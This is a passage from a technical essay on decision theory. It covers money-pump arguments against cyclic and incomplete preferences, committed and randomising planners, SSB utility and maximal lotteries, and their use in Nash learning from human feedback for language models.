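Rabinowicz rejects the objection that commitment adds a hidden option. He thinks the objection would be fair if choosing a plan and following it were a single decision, but "a resolute agent is not a robot" and can deviate at each step. This defence doesn't cover a program that executes a stored list of moves. A different defence applies if the program's designers made it a committed planner before it met the exploiter. It then doesn't choose to become one at the first offer, so the exploiter cannot charge it for that choice.

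The second-order reading seems to reduce to the fine-grained one. The agent's preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about, so if it cares about steadfastness, that concern already belongs in its ordinary preferences over outcomes. Gustafsson concludes that the second-order level adds nothing to them.

Under the fine-grained reading, the agent's preferences over fully described outcomes may not be cyclic, and the pump may be impossible, because each description restricts which trees an outcome can appear in. The LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* likewise lists, among the money pump's assumptions, that past trades do not affect the agent's current preferences. Gustafsson objects that an agent has no good reason to care about a plan merely because it once adopted that plan. The agent preferred C to A even when it decided to keep A, so if we leave the plan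 out of the descriptions, the agent has never wanted to make the choice that the plan prescribes.

An agent might instead care about not being money pumped. Gustafsson's sunk-cost reply covers the third offer of the standard pump, but one can object that nothing is sunk at the first offer of the upfront pump, because the agent still has A. Gustafsson answers that once the agent has refused to pay, it can no longer be pumped, so its aversion to being pumped no longer affects its choice and it will take B. Since the agent can foresee this, it should treat A as already lost. An agent with this aversion would refuse the first offer and finish with B, as the self-regulating planner does.

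The conservative reading never requires the agent to choose against its preference, so it is useless here. It can help when the agent has a preferential gap between following the plan and deviating from it, but Gustafsson denies that deviating would then be irrational. The agent may have originally rejected a worse option only because a better version was available, and that reason no longer applies if the better version is gone. Rabinowicz suggested the approach in 1995, though Gustafsson is unsure whether Rabinowicz meant it as a requirement or only as something an agent can reasonably expect of itself.

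That leaves the counter-preferential reading, which keeps both the preferences and the decision tree unchanged. It is the most natural description of the stored plan for a planner that is supposed to act on cyclic preferences without replacing them. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to choose an option when, all things considered, one prefers another that is available. He limits this to cases with finitely many options, since with infinitely many there may always be a better one. But cyclic preferences create the same difficulty with just three. An agent choosing directly among A, B and C has to choose against some preference, so it's a little strange to rule this out when the choice is spread over several offers.

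### Whether only reachable options matter

Most of these objections rely on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. The counter-preferential reading openly violates this principle. Revision, constraint and the fine-grained reading avoid violating it by changing the agent's preferences, its abilities or the outcomes at the later choice. Gustafsson can then reply that the agent no longer has the original preferences or no longer faces the original problem. If the principle is true, commitment is therefore hard to defend.

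There is a good case for ignoring the earlier plan when judging an offer. Suppose two agents both hold A and have the same cyclic preferences, and each gets one final offer to swap A for C. The first agent had planned to keep A, while the second has no past dealings with the exploiter. Each would end up with C by accepting and A by refusing. If the second agent should accept, it is hard to explain why the first should not.

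One explanation, which Gustafsson takes from the philosopher David Gauthier, is that carrying out the plan still serves the agent's ends. The agent gets A by carrying it out, whereas without the plan it would have paid and ended up with A-minus. Gustafsson grants that this is a reason to adopt the plan. But at the last offer, the alternative to A is C rather than A-minus, and the agent prefers C to A.

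Another answer is that an agent with a memory doesn't need separability. It can look at the whole decision tree, rule out every final result in which it has paid and gained nothing, choose among the rest, and remember its decision. It will sometimes turn down a trade that looks attractive on its own, but its preferences don't require it to judge each trade separately. Ignoring its past may be the mistake if the agent loses money only when it does so.

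This reply is right that separability is a substantial assumption, and Gustafsson lists it among his premises. But the principle does not require the agent to forget anything. The agent in the upfront pump knows the whole tree from the beginning and may remember every step. Under separability, those memories give it no reason to refuse C. A defender of commitment has to argue that they do, and can't just say that refusing would have been a good policy, since that is what the other side disputes.

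The philosopher Johanna Thoma, whose view Gustafsson discusses, traces the dispute to two different aims an agent might have. If the agent aims at each moment to bring about the prospect it prefers at that moment, backward induction makes sense. If it aims to do well by its preferences over the options it had at the start, it makes sense to judge a sequence of choices by the plans available then. Thoma argues that neither aim supports both ways of judging. Gustafsson sees no problem with adopting both, because they never conflict for an agent that satisfies expected utility theory. If preferences that don't satisfy the theory force an agent to violate one of them, he takes that as evidence against those preferences.

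That answer doesn't help someone who has to build a planner for preferences that are already cyclic. The designer must decide which standard to give up, and choosing the committed planner means giving up the first.

Another of Gustafsson's remarks seems to favour the committed planner. The philosopher Brian Hedden compares an agent at different times to players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each act rationally but together do worse than they could have. Gustafsson replies that the players have conflicting preferences, whereas the agent has the same preferences throughout. Its earlier and later selves also act in sequence, with full knowledge of what has happened, so they should have no trouble coordinating. But if they ought to coordinate, the obvious way is to agree on a plan and keep to it, and under separability they have no reason to keep to it when the last offer comes.

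### Commitment as self-control

Rabinowicz takes a middle position. He accepts that people can be resolute, to varying degrees and more easily over short periods than long ones. He thinks resoluteness is a desirable ability that training can improve, but he denies that rationality requires it. Whether a decision is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values when it decides. The agent should treat its power to control its later choices like any other fact about its situation.

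His proposed compromise, wise choice, has the agent consider only plans that it expects it would actually carry out if it adopted them. It then picks a plan that leads to an outcome worth choosing. In the upfront pump, the result depends on how much temptation the agent can resist:

- With no self-control, it can expect to carry out only the plans that end in A-minus or B. It prefers A-minus, so it pays, just as it would by backward induction.
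- If it can resist a preference with a margin of 1, it can also turn down B for the sake of C. The available results are then A-minus, B and C.
- If it can resist a margin of 2, it can turn down C and keep A, so every result is available.

A little self-control may not be enough to keep a planner from paying. In the second case, the planner still can't reach A, and nothing else covers A-minus, so it may pay if it uses the uncovered set. If it instead broke the cycle by deleting the weakest preference, it would end up with C. In the third case, A covers A-minus, so the planner using the uncovered set never pays.

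This is a useful way to think about planners that carry out their plans imperfectly. If there is a substantial chance that a planner will give in when offered C, then the plan to keep A leads to a gamble between A and C, and the planner should compare that gamble with the alternatives. If it assumed perfect commitment instead, it would mispredict its own later choices, as a naive planner does.

### What commitment costs

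The most obvious drawback is that the agent sometimes refuses an option it prefers. At the last offer of the upfront pump, a planner committed to A turns down C, which is free and which it prefers by a margin of 2. No further offers remain, so refusing doesn't protect it from anything. A planner could make this less severe by committing to C, which requires it to refuse B, an option it prefers by a margin of only 1. But considered alone, that offer is still a free improvement that the planner rejects, and with a cycle of strict preferences it can't avoid all such refusals.

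In Gustafsson's pump with gambles, the committed planner rejects an improvement whatever it draws. If it draws A, it refuses C less two payments; if B, it refuses A less two payments; and if C, it refuses B less two payments. But before the draw, it preferred the gamble of always refusing to the gamble of always accepting. The case for commitment is fairly strong here, because always accepting costs the agent two payments on every draw and leaves its chances of getting A, B and C unchanged.

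The example also shows that the agent's choice depends on when it makes its plan. If it plans before the draw, it compares gambles and can keep G1. If it plans just after drawing A, it compares A with C minus two payments and accepts the swap. A committed planner that makes a new plan at every offer is just a naive planner, so the standard money pump can exploit it.

Moving the start further back has its own problems. Suppose the agent could have had A a year ago but took B, and today a stranger offers it A-minus for B. If the plan started a year ago, accepting would leave the agent with A-minus when it could have had A, so a committed planner might refuse, and keep refusing for as long as it remembers the earlier choice. If the plan starts today, accepting is an improvement. The preferences don't determine which starting point is right. A designer might have the agent start a new plan whenever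 it meets an unconnected set of offers, but then an exploiter can gain by making connected offers look unconnected.

Unforeseen offers are harder still to handle, because the stored plan includes no response to them. Suppose the agent holds A and knows only that it can swap A for C. It plans to make that swap and does, and then someone offers B for C. If it replans using only what is now available, it accepts, and when a third offer of A-minus for B arrives, it accepts that too. It has gone once around the cycle and ended up with less than it started with, even though it followed every plan it made. Strictly, this isn't a money pump, because the agent didn't know all the offers in advance, but a real exploiter has good reason to hide the later ones.

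The planner could instead refuse everything it had not planned for. That would stop the losses, but the planner would also turn down a new option D that it prefers to A, B and C. Replanning only when an offer brings in something new is more sensible, but it would not have prevented the payment in the example, because B and the chance to buy back A were both new when they appeared. The planner would also need to take account of what it had already given up, and its original plan contains no instruction to do that.

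## Planners that randomise over policies

A committed planner must first choose a plan, but in the pumps so far, the uncovered set allows it to aim for A, B or C and gives it no reason to choose one over the others. It could choose at random. If it sets the probabilities by the margins, it can always find a lottery (a probability distribution over the options) such that the agent prefers no single option or other lottery to it, even when the preferences form a cycle.

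### Comparing lotteries by their expected margin

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn extended margins from options to lotteries in 1982, with what he called skew-symmetric bilinear utility, or SSB utility. To compare two lotteries, one imagines drawing a result from each independently and takes the average margin of the first result over the second:

φ(p, q) = sum over all x and y of p(x) × q(y) × φ(x, y).

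Here p(x) is the probability that lottery p gives x, q(y) is the probability that lottery q gives y, and φ(x, y) is the margin of x over y. The agent prefers p to q if φ(p, q) is positive. "Skew-symmetric" means the margin of y over x is the negative of the margin of x over y. "Bilinear" means margins between lotteries are probability-weighted averages of margins between options.

In the running example, the agent prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 1, and C to A by 2. A coin toss between A and B has an expected margin over C of ½ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = −½, so the agent prefers C to the coin toss.

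Expected utility is the special case of SSB utility in which every margin is the difference between two utilities. The agent then prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. SSB utility also allows margins that can't be written as such differences, so it can represent cyclic preferences.

### A lottery that nothing beats

Suppose the agent draws A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/2. The table compares this lottery with each option and with A-minus, assuming the payment changes each margin by 0.1.

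| Compared with | When it draws A | When it draws B | When it draws C | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 × (−3) = −1 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 × 3 = 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 × (−1) = −1/2 | 0 |
| C | 1/6 × (−2) = −1/3 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| A-minus | 1/6 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 1/3 × (−2.9) = −0.97 | 1/2 × 2.1 = 1.05 | 0.1 |

No option beats the lottery. No other lottery beats it either, because its margin over any other lottery is an average of the numbers in the last column.

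John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that such a lottery exists for any finite set of options. Suppose two players each choose a lottery, and the second pays the first the expected margin of the first player's lottery over the second's. By the theorem, there is an amount v such that the first player can guarantee receiving at least v and the second can guarantee paying at most v. The players are in the same position and one's gain is the other's loss, so v = −v, and v must be zero. The first player therefore has a lottery that guarantees at least zero, which means no other lottery beats it.

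In a cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Oddly, if the agent comes to prefer A to B more strongly, the extra probability goes to C. A now beats B by more, so the lottery must give more probability to C, which beats A, to avoid losing to A.

Small changes in the margins usually change the lottery only slightly. In the twelve-rater example, one rater's change of mind moved C from first to last in the repaired ranking, but it moves the unbeaten lottery's probabilities for A, B and C only from 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The lottery can still jump when the cycle disappears. As the margin of C over A shrinks towards zero, the lottery approaches A with probability 1/4 and C with probability 3/4. If the agent then comes to prefer A to C even slightly, A beats both other options and gets all the probability.

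Adding slightly worse copies of an option does not change an unbeaten lottery, but it could reorder a repaired ranking. An unbeaten lottery's expected margin over itself is zero, and its margin over each option is at least zero, so its margin over any option it might draw must be exactly zero. Its margin over A-minus, a slightly worse copy of A, is higher than its margin over A and therefore positive, so the lottery never draws A-minus.

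Voting theorists call these lotteries maximal lotteries when the margins come from majority votes. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give an example in which 100 delegates vote on four budgets. The first budget beats the second by 40 votes, the second beats the third by 10, and the third beats the first by 10. The unbeaten mixture gives these three budgets weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and gives the fourth no weight. Because money is divisible, the delegates can combine the budgets in those proportions instead of drawing one at random, which means spending 25% on education, 30% on health and so on. Brandl and Brandt note that this assumes each delegate's preferences are linear, which rules out diminishing returns to spending on one department.

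### Finding an unbeaten plan

In a decision tree, each plan leads to a lottery over outcomes, and a planner can also randomise over plans. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, prove that a planner can find an unbeaten randomised plan in time polynomial in the size of the tree. If the planner cannot randomise, there may be no unbeaten plan, so they look for the plan whose worst defeat is smallest. In the running example that is C, which loses to B by 1, while A loses to C by 2 and B loses to A by 3. Finding such a plan in a general tree is NP-hard, even though there are fewer plans to choose from without randomisation.

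Part of the reason is that finding the best reply to a fixed lottery is an ordinary planning problem. The planner gives each outcome a reward equal to its expected margin over that lottery, then uses backward induction to find the plan with the highest expected reward. In 2015, Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, in *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions*, used this in a method called double oracle for Markov decision processes. These are models in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The method builds up a short list of plans. On the running example it works as follows:

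- It starts with a plan that leads to A. Against A, B scores −3 and C scores 2, so it adds C to the list.
- With only A and C on the list, the unbeaten choice is C. Against C, A scores −2 and B scores 1, so it adds B.
- With all three on the list, the unbeaten lottery is 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Every option scores 0 against it, so the method stops.

The list often stays short even when there are too many plans to write out. Gilbert (2017), in *Oracle-based Algorithms for Optimizing Sophisticated Decision Criteria*, tested several methods on random trees. In trees with 1,365 choice points, solving a single linear program took about 54 seconds, while a variant of double oracle took 0.06 seconds. The variant took about two seconds in trees with 21,845 choice points.

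If the agent's preferences concern the total it has earned by the end, the planner also has to include the running total in the state. In an example from Gilbert, an agent wants to finish with at least 11. It first receives 2 or 5 with equal probability, then chooses between a gamble that pays 7 with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise, and a second that pays 0 or 9 with equal probability. Always taking the first gamble succeeds 30% of the time, and always taking the second succeeds 50% of the time. Taking the first after receiving 5 and the second after receiving 2 succeeds 55% of the time.

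The planner can randomise once at the start or again at each step. Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues use three dice to show this in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*. The first die usually rolls higher than the second, the second higher than the third, and the third higher than the first. No policy beats throwing them with probabilities 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13 respectively. If the agent must decide whether to throw the first die before choosing between the other two, it can pick a die at the start using those probabilities and stick to it. Or it can throw the first die with probability 3/13 and otherwise choose the second with probability 3/10 and the third with probability 7/10. The chance of rolling each number is the same either way.

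The same paper adapts these ideas for an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to learn from experience. The agent repeatedly plays the best reply to the average of its own past policies. Over time, the frequencies of its results approach those of an unbeaten policy. This guarantee covers the record as a whole, but someone who knew that record could still predict the agent's next policy fairly well.

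### Decisions without a fixed end

These methods assume that the problem ends after a known number of steps, when the agent compares results. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that may continue indefinitely. It replaces the reward function of a Markov decision process with margins between pairs of moments, each consisting of a state and the action taken in it, and calls the result a Markov decision contest. For instance, a designer might compare two moments of a robot's behaviour by position, speed and stability, and prefer whichever is better on two of the three. This can produce a cycle of preferences, as with May's marriage partners.

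Under each policy, the agent spends some long-run share of its time in each kind of moment. To compare two policies, one draws a moment from each according to these shares and takes the expected margin. A policy is optimal if its expected margin against every other policy is at least zero. If the running example recurs forever, the agent spends 1/6 of its time on A, 1/3 on B and 1/2 on C under an optimal policy.

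The results assume that the process is unichain, meaning that under any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, the agent eventually moves around a single group of states, wherever it began. Under this assumption, Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that there is an optimal policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. This doesn't contradict the 2023 theorem on step-by-step planning, which requires transitive preferences, because that theorem concerns policies that are best after every history, while an optimal policy here only has to be unbeaten in the long run.

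They also show that a linear program can find the optimal policy in polynomial time. With ten states and three actions in each, there are 59,049 policies that never randomise, but the program has only 41 variables and 71 constraints. The number of constraints grows with the number of states times the number of actions, much more slowly than the number of policies.

For larger problems, they propose an algorithm called Hedged Policy Iteration, which repeats three steps:

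- Measure how much time the current policy spends in each kind of moment.
- Estimate how well each action does in the long run against the current policy, by expected margin.
- Raise the probability of actions that do well and lower that of actions that do badly.

In the running example, the algorithm starts with probabilities of 1/3 each. Against that mixture, A and C each score 1/3 and B scores −2/3, so the algorithm shifts probability from B to A and C. As C becomes more common, B does better, because B beats C, so the probabilities may keep cycling without settling. The average over all the rounds does approach an unbeaten policy, and the algorithm returns a policy that matches this average. The upper bound on that policy's largest possible defeat is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The proof also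 assumes that the states do not recur in a fixed cycle.

Colaço Carr and colleagues compared two deep-learning versions of the algorithm with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a method from 2024, on 13 simulated robot tasks. Most of the tasks had up to 2,048 steps, and only two had cyclic preferences. In one of these two, a walking robot preferred height to speed, speed to stability, and stability to height, so an unbeaten policy has to spend a third of its time on each. Both versions learned faster than the 2024 method on both cyclic tasks. On the other 11 tasks, which used ordinary rewards, one version did clearly better than the 2024 method on seven and the other did so on six, and each did clearly worse on one.

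The likely reason is that the earlier method compares whole episodes and credits every step with the same average result, while the new one compares individual moments. When Colaço Carr and colleagues made more steps share a result, performance got worse in most environments. These experiments measured how quickly the algorithms learn and did not include attempts to exploit the trained agents.

### Language models trained to be unbeaten

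Developers of language models can train towards a policy that no other policy beats on average, instead of towards the highest reward. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, starts with a neural network that, given a prompt and two responses, estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first response. Unlike a reward model, this network can represent cyclic preferences. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the developer then trains two language models against each other, each to produce responses that people would prefer to the other's. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, neither model can improve its chances by changing its policy alone. Because both models have the same options, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

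Self-play does this with a single model. The model generates several responses to a prompt, and the preference network compares them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses that usually win. As the model changes, the competing responses change too, so a response that once did well may start losing. Colaço Carr and colleagues cite four papers from 2024 and 2025 as showing that such methods consistently outperform reward maximisation when interactions are short. Their own experiments involve longer interactions, but with robots rather than conversations.

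Liu and colleagues work out when a model trained in this way would vary its answers, assuming there is no penalty for moving away from the original model, as there usually is. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the trained model always gives that response. Otherwise it mixes responses, using at least three if there are no ties. Such a winner is rare among many randomly ranked responses, so they expect mixing to be common. They see it as a way to preserve minority preferences.

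The mixture isn't proportional to those preferences. A third of the twelve raters rank A first, a quarter rank B first and five-twelfths rank C first, but the unbeaten policy gives A only a sixth of the time. And when three of five raters rank Z first, it always gives Z, so the other two never get their first choice. Nash learning seems better described as a way to respect majority preferences when they form a cycle than as a way to represent everyone.

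### A pump after the draw

An agent that holds an unbeaten lottery would not pay to exchange it for anything else. This may not protect the agent from money pumps, because it no longer holds the lottery once it has drawn an option. Suppose that all three margins are 1, so that the unbeaten lottery gives A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. After the draw, the exploiter offers to swap the result for the option that the agent prefers to it, for a fee that lowers the margin by 0.1. The agent knows about these offers in advance.

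| Draw | Probability | Offer | Margin for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | C less the fee | 0.9 |
| B | 1/3 | A less the fee | 0.9 |
| C | 1/3 | B less the fee | 0.9 |

If the agent judges the offer by its preference between the two options, it accepts every time. It ends up with a 1/3 chance each of A, B and C, less the fee, when it could have had the same lottery for free by refusing every offer. This works like the later offers in Gustafsson's gamble-based pump, except that here the agent does the randomising itself.

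Uneven margins don't prevent this. In the running example, the lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The exploiter can announce that it will always make an offer after A, half the time after B and a third of the time after C. Each swap then happens with probability 1/6. Each option gains as much probability as it loses, so the agent ends up with its original lottery and pays the fee half the time.

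A planner that draws again at every offer isn't safe in the standard pump either. When offered C for A, it draws A with probability 1/6 and stops. Otherwise it accepts. At the next offer, A is no longer available and A-minus takes its place in the cycle, so the planner draws C and stops about half the time. Otherwise it takes B, then pays for A-minus because the agent prefers A-minus to B. Overall, it pays about five times in twelve.

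### Which decision needs commitment

As in the gamble-based pump, the loss depends on the planner making a fresh decision when the offer arrives. Before the draw, the agent prefers always refusing the offer to always accepting it, by 0.1. A committed planner acts on that preference, so it keeps A if it draws A. A planner that has drawn A loses only if it sets that preference aside and decides again based on whether the agent prefers C minus the fee to A.

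Foresight alone doesn't help the agent avoid the fee. An agent that knows it will accept whatever the exploiter offers can foresee that drawing will lead to paying the fee, but picking A, B or C outright also leads to a paid swap. Letting a backward-induction planner randomise between accepting and refusing the offer doesn't help either, because it strictly prefers accepting to refusing and to any mixture of the two.

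Brandl and Brandt argue that an agent with access to mixtures could choose its favourite and "would not be tempted to exchange it" later. This is true of a divided budget, where the agent keeps the mixture, and of a lottery before the draw. After the draw, it is true only if the agent sticks to its earlier choice, because the agent prefers some other option to whichever one it drew.

Gilbert and Spanjaard say explicitly that their planner chooses a plan at the root of the tree and commits to it. They contrast it with a planner that works backwards and can be money-pumped. Their example overstates how easily this second planner can be pumped. They have it accept every trade in a simple three-trade cycle, but it would stop at C if refusing a trade ended the dealings.

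A system built around a language model could run into the same problem. Suppose it samples a response from an unbeaten policy, then uses the same preference network to decide whether to pay for a particular revision. If the possible responses form a cycle with equal margins and the system can always buy the response that beats its draft, it will always pay, but its final responses will have the same distribution as its drafts. The developer could avoid this expense by including revisions in the policies that the system compares during training, then using the trained policy to decide whether to buy a revision.

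Long-run averages offer another partial solution. Suppose the draw and the offer recur forever, and the agent judges its policies by the criterion for Markov decision contests. Always refusing then beats always accepting. This holds after a draw as well as before it, because in a unichain process the available long-run shares don't depend on where the agent starts. So a planner that re-solves the whole problem after drawing A will still refuse, without having to remember an earlier plan. However, events that happen only a limited number of times don't affect the long-run averages, so the agent may pay a thousand fees as long as it eventually stops.

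### Why the method violates independence

The independence axiom of expected utility theory resembles the condition about gambles in the 2023 theorem: a preference for p over q should survive mixing each with the same chance of a third lottery r. Under SSB utility, if the agent gets p or q with probability α and r otherwise, the margin between the two mixtures is

α² φ(p, q) + α(1 − α) [φ(p, r) + φ(r, q)].

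When margins are differences in utility, the expression in square brackets equals φ(p, q) and the total is α φ(p, q), so the preference keeps its direction, as independence requires. In a cycle, the bracketed expression can have the opposite sign and outweigh the first term, reversing the preference.

The pump after the draw gives an example. The agent prefers C less the fee to A by 0.9. Suppose it accepts the exploiter's offer only if it draws A, and otherwise keeps B or C. If its preferences satisfied independence, it would prefer this policy to always refusing, because the two policies differ only when it draws A, and it prefers the swap in that case. In the formula, α is 1/3, p is C less the fee, q is A, and r gives B or C with equal probability. The margin is 1/9 × 0.9 + 2/9 × (−0.6 + 0) ≈ −0.03, so the agent prefers always refusing. This is because swapping A for C makes C more likely,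 and the agent prefers B to C.

The agent also needs commitment because, without independence, the best plan can include a choice that the agent no longer prefers when it gets there.

Such conflicts can arise without a cycle. Gilbert and Spanjaard use a version of the Allais paradox, in which most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Someone with these preferences who has a one in four chance of reaching the first choice will plan to gamble, but will prefer the certain money if they reach it. SSB utility can represent both preferences, but it doesn't remove the conflict between them.

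### What randomising costs

A randomising planner may do different things in the same situation. An employer with only one job to fill has to hire whichever candidate the draw selects, and a guarantee about the average margin may not reassure them much. In the running example, the draw selects B a third of the time, although the agent prefers A to B by 3. Gilbert and Spanjaard accept that a decision maker may refuse to use a lottery, so they also study plans without one. If the choice recurs or the options are divisible, the agent can often avoid the gamble by alternating or combining the options in the right proportions.

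The planner also needs to know how strong each preference is. In the running example, the directions of the preferences are enough to determine that all three options belong in the lottery, but the probabilities depend on the margins. Votes provide these margins directly. A single person who can easily say that they prefer A to B may struggle to say whether that preference is three times as strong as their preference for B over C. Colaço Carr and colleagues interpret a margin as the amount of utility the agent would trade to have one result instead of the other. This amount is difficult to measure when no single utility function fits the preferences.

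One way around this is to set every margin to 1. The agent then prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better result when it draws once from each. Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues recommend this for a racing driver who wants to beat rivals on the same track. A reward function would need a penalty for crashing, and different penalties would produce very different driving, but comparing results requires only a ranking of finishing times, with a crash last. Equal margins suit the driver because the size of a win doesn't matter, but in the running example they would change the lottery from 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 to 1/3 each, which discards information about what the agent wants.

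SSB utility also cannot represent preferential gaps, because it requires a margin for every pair. A margin of zero represents indifference, and any other margin represents a preference.

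## Planners for incomplete preferences that remember what they turned down

Agents with preferential gaps need a different kind of planner. The gaps can leave the planner with several acceptable options, and a series of individually acceptable choices can add up to a loss.

### Souring and sweetening

Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, even if A is made slightly worse (A-minus) or slightly better (A-plus). The agents with cyclic preferences, by contrast, do have a preference between A-minus and B. This agent starts with A and knows in advance what it will be offered.

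| Test | First offer | Second offer, if it accepts the first | Result to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring pump | B for A | A-minus for B | A-minus, when it could have kept A |
| Single-sweetening pump | B for A | A-plus for B | A, when it could have had A-plus |

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the souring pump in 1997. The trades that turn a sound apple into a bruised one are an example. In the sweetening pump, the agent only misses out on a gain. Neither pump is forcing, but a planner that tosses a fair coin whenever it has no preference will keep A half the time in the sweetening pump and so miss A-plus.

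### Trading only for what the agent prefers

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. He pictures the agent as a committee of subagents, each of which has a complete ranking and can veto any trade. In an example by Wentworth and David Lorell, two friends share a pizza. John ranks the toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't rank anchovy against either. If each member's ranking is consistent, requiring unanimity never produces a cycle. It leaves gaps where a majority vote might have produced one.

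This rule passes the souring test. The agent doesn't prefer B to A, so it refuses the first offer and keeps A. It fails the sweetening test for the same reason. If the friends have a mushroom pizza and can get pepperoni only by trading for anchovy first, John vetoes the anchovy, and they keep the mushroom although both would rather have pepperoni.

The rule treats whatever the agent happens to hold as special, which makes it safe but also makes it miss gains. It doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences, because that agent strictly prefers every trade in the standard money pump.

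### Remembering refused options

The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests a different rule, under which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the souring pump, the agent may swap A for B, but it has then turned down A, so it must refuse A-minus. It ends up with A or B. An agent that began with B and never had the chance to choose A can still accept A-minus.

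The committed planner from earlier sometimes has to refuse an option it prefers, but this agent doesn't, because it never preferred A-minus to B. It uses its memory only to make choices that its preferences don't determine.

When the agent trades one option for another and its strict preferences are transitive, the rule always leaves it a permitted choice and never makes it go against a preference. To prove this, suppose that so far the agent has not turned down anything it prefers to what it holds. This is true at the start, when it has turned down nothing. Now someone offers it a new option:

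- If the agent does not prefer the new option to what it holds, it can keep what it holds. Nothing it has turned down, including the new option, is better.
- If it does prefer the new option, it can take it. Had it earlier turned down something better still, then by transitivity it would also prefer that to what it holds, which contradicts the supposition. What it now gives up is worse than what it gets.

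The supposition therefore remains true after either choice, so the argument applies again to the next offer. The agent may also take a new option that it can't rank against what it holds, as long as it hasn't turned down anything better than the new option. However many trades there are, it never ends up with something worse than an option it gave up or refused.

Thornley argues for the same conclusion in decision trees, but also assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming and predicts its own later choices. If these assumptions fail, the agent could reach a point where every remaining option is worse than one it turned down. Thornley would attribute that loss to the agent's ignorance, not its preferences.

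### Where memory fails

The proof needs transitivity, and with cyclic preferences the rule can leave the agent with no permitted choice. In the pump with repeated offers, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A first swaps A for C. The exploiter then offers B. The agent prefers B to C, but the rule makes it keep C because it has already turned down A, which it prefers to B. When the exploiter offers B again, the agent has turned down both A and B, so the rule permits neither B, which is worse than A, nor C, which is worse than B.

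Once the agent has turned down all three options, the rule can never again permit any of them, because each is worse than one of the others. The planner therefore needs a fallback. If it uses its preference between the two options in front of it, it takes B. The exploiter then needs only one more stage to offer A-minus. This creates another deadlock, the planner falls back on the same preference, and the agent pays.

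The rule stops the standard pump, where refusing B ends the dealings and leaves the agent with C, but backward induction does at least as well there. Remembering refused options protects an agent with incomplete preferences as long as its strict preferences are transitive, but it isn't a general defence for an agent with cyclic preferences.

### Gustafsson's case for complete preferences

The souring pump alone is weak evidence that gaps are irrational, because it doesn't force the agent into a loss. Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump is meant to force the agent to pay. It adds a premise about caution, like the one in his reply about endless series of offers. The premise rules out an option that may turn out worse than anything the alternative permits.

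Such a pump needs only four offers. The agent holds A, cannot rank any version of A against any version of B, and ends the dealings by accepting an offer. The exploiter offers A-minus, then A less two payments, then B, then B less a payment. From last to first, the agent reasons as follows:

| Offer | Result if it accepts | Possible results if it refuses | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| B less a payment | B less a payment | A | either |
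| B | B | A, or B less a payment | accept |
| A less two payments | A less two payments | B | either |
| A-minus | A-minus | B, or A less two payments | accept |

Caution rules out refusing B, because refusing might leave the agent with a worse version of B and can't lead to anything it prefers to B. It also rules out refusing A-minus, which might leave the agent with a worse version of A and can't lead to anything it prefers. So the agent pays at once, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

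The memory rule breaks this chain. An agent that has turned down B cannot take a worse version of B, and one that has turned down A-minus cannot take A less two payments. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B, so caution no longer gives the agent a reason to pay.

The memory rule violates the premise called Decision-Tree Separability, which implies that an agent choosing between B and A less two payments has no reason to care that it could have had A-minus earlier. Gustafsson would say that the memory rule is unjustified for the same reason that commitment is. I think this objection has less force here than it had against a planner for cyclic preferences, since the agent isn't passing up anything it wants more.

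Taken literally, the rule still lets the agent accept A-minus, because the agent has not yet turned anything down when the exploiter offers it. The rule also lets the agent keep A in the sweetening pump and miss A-plus. To prevent both, the planner has to consider future options as well as the ones it has turned down, and count an option as available if some plan leads to it.

Thornley uses the memory rule against a wider claim, common in writing on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse for it than another it could have followed. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Under the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive and meet two conditions about gambles,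 but the theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

That leaves money-pump arguments, whose premises one can deny. Completeness matters especially because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions assume it. Thornley seems right about what the theorems prove. Whether capable agents would still tend to lose their preferential gaps is a separate, harder question.

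### Dynamic Strong Maximality

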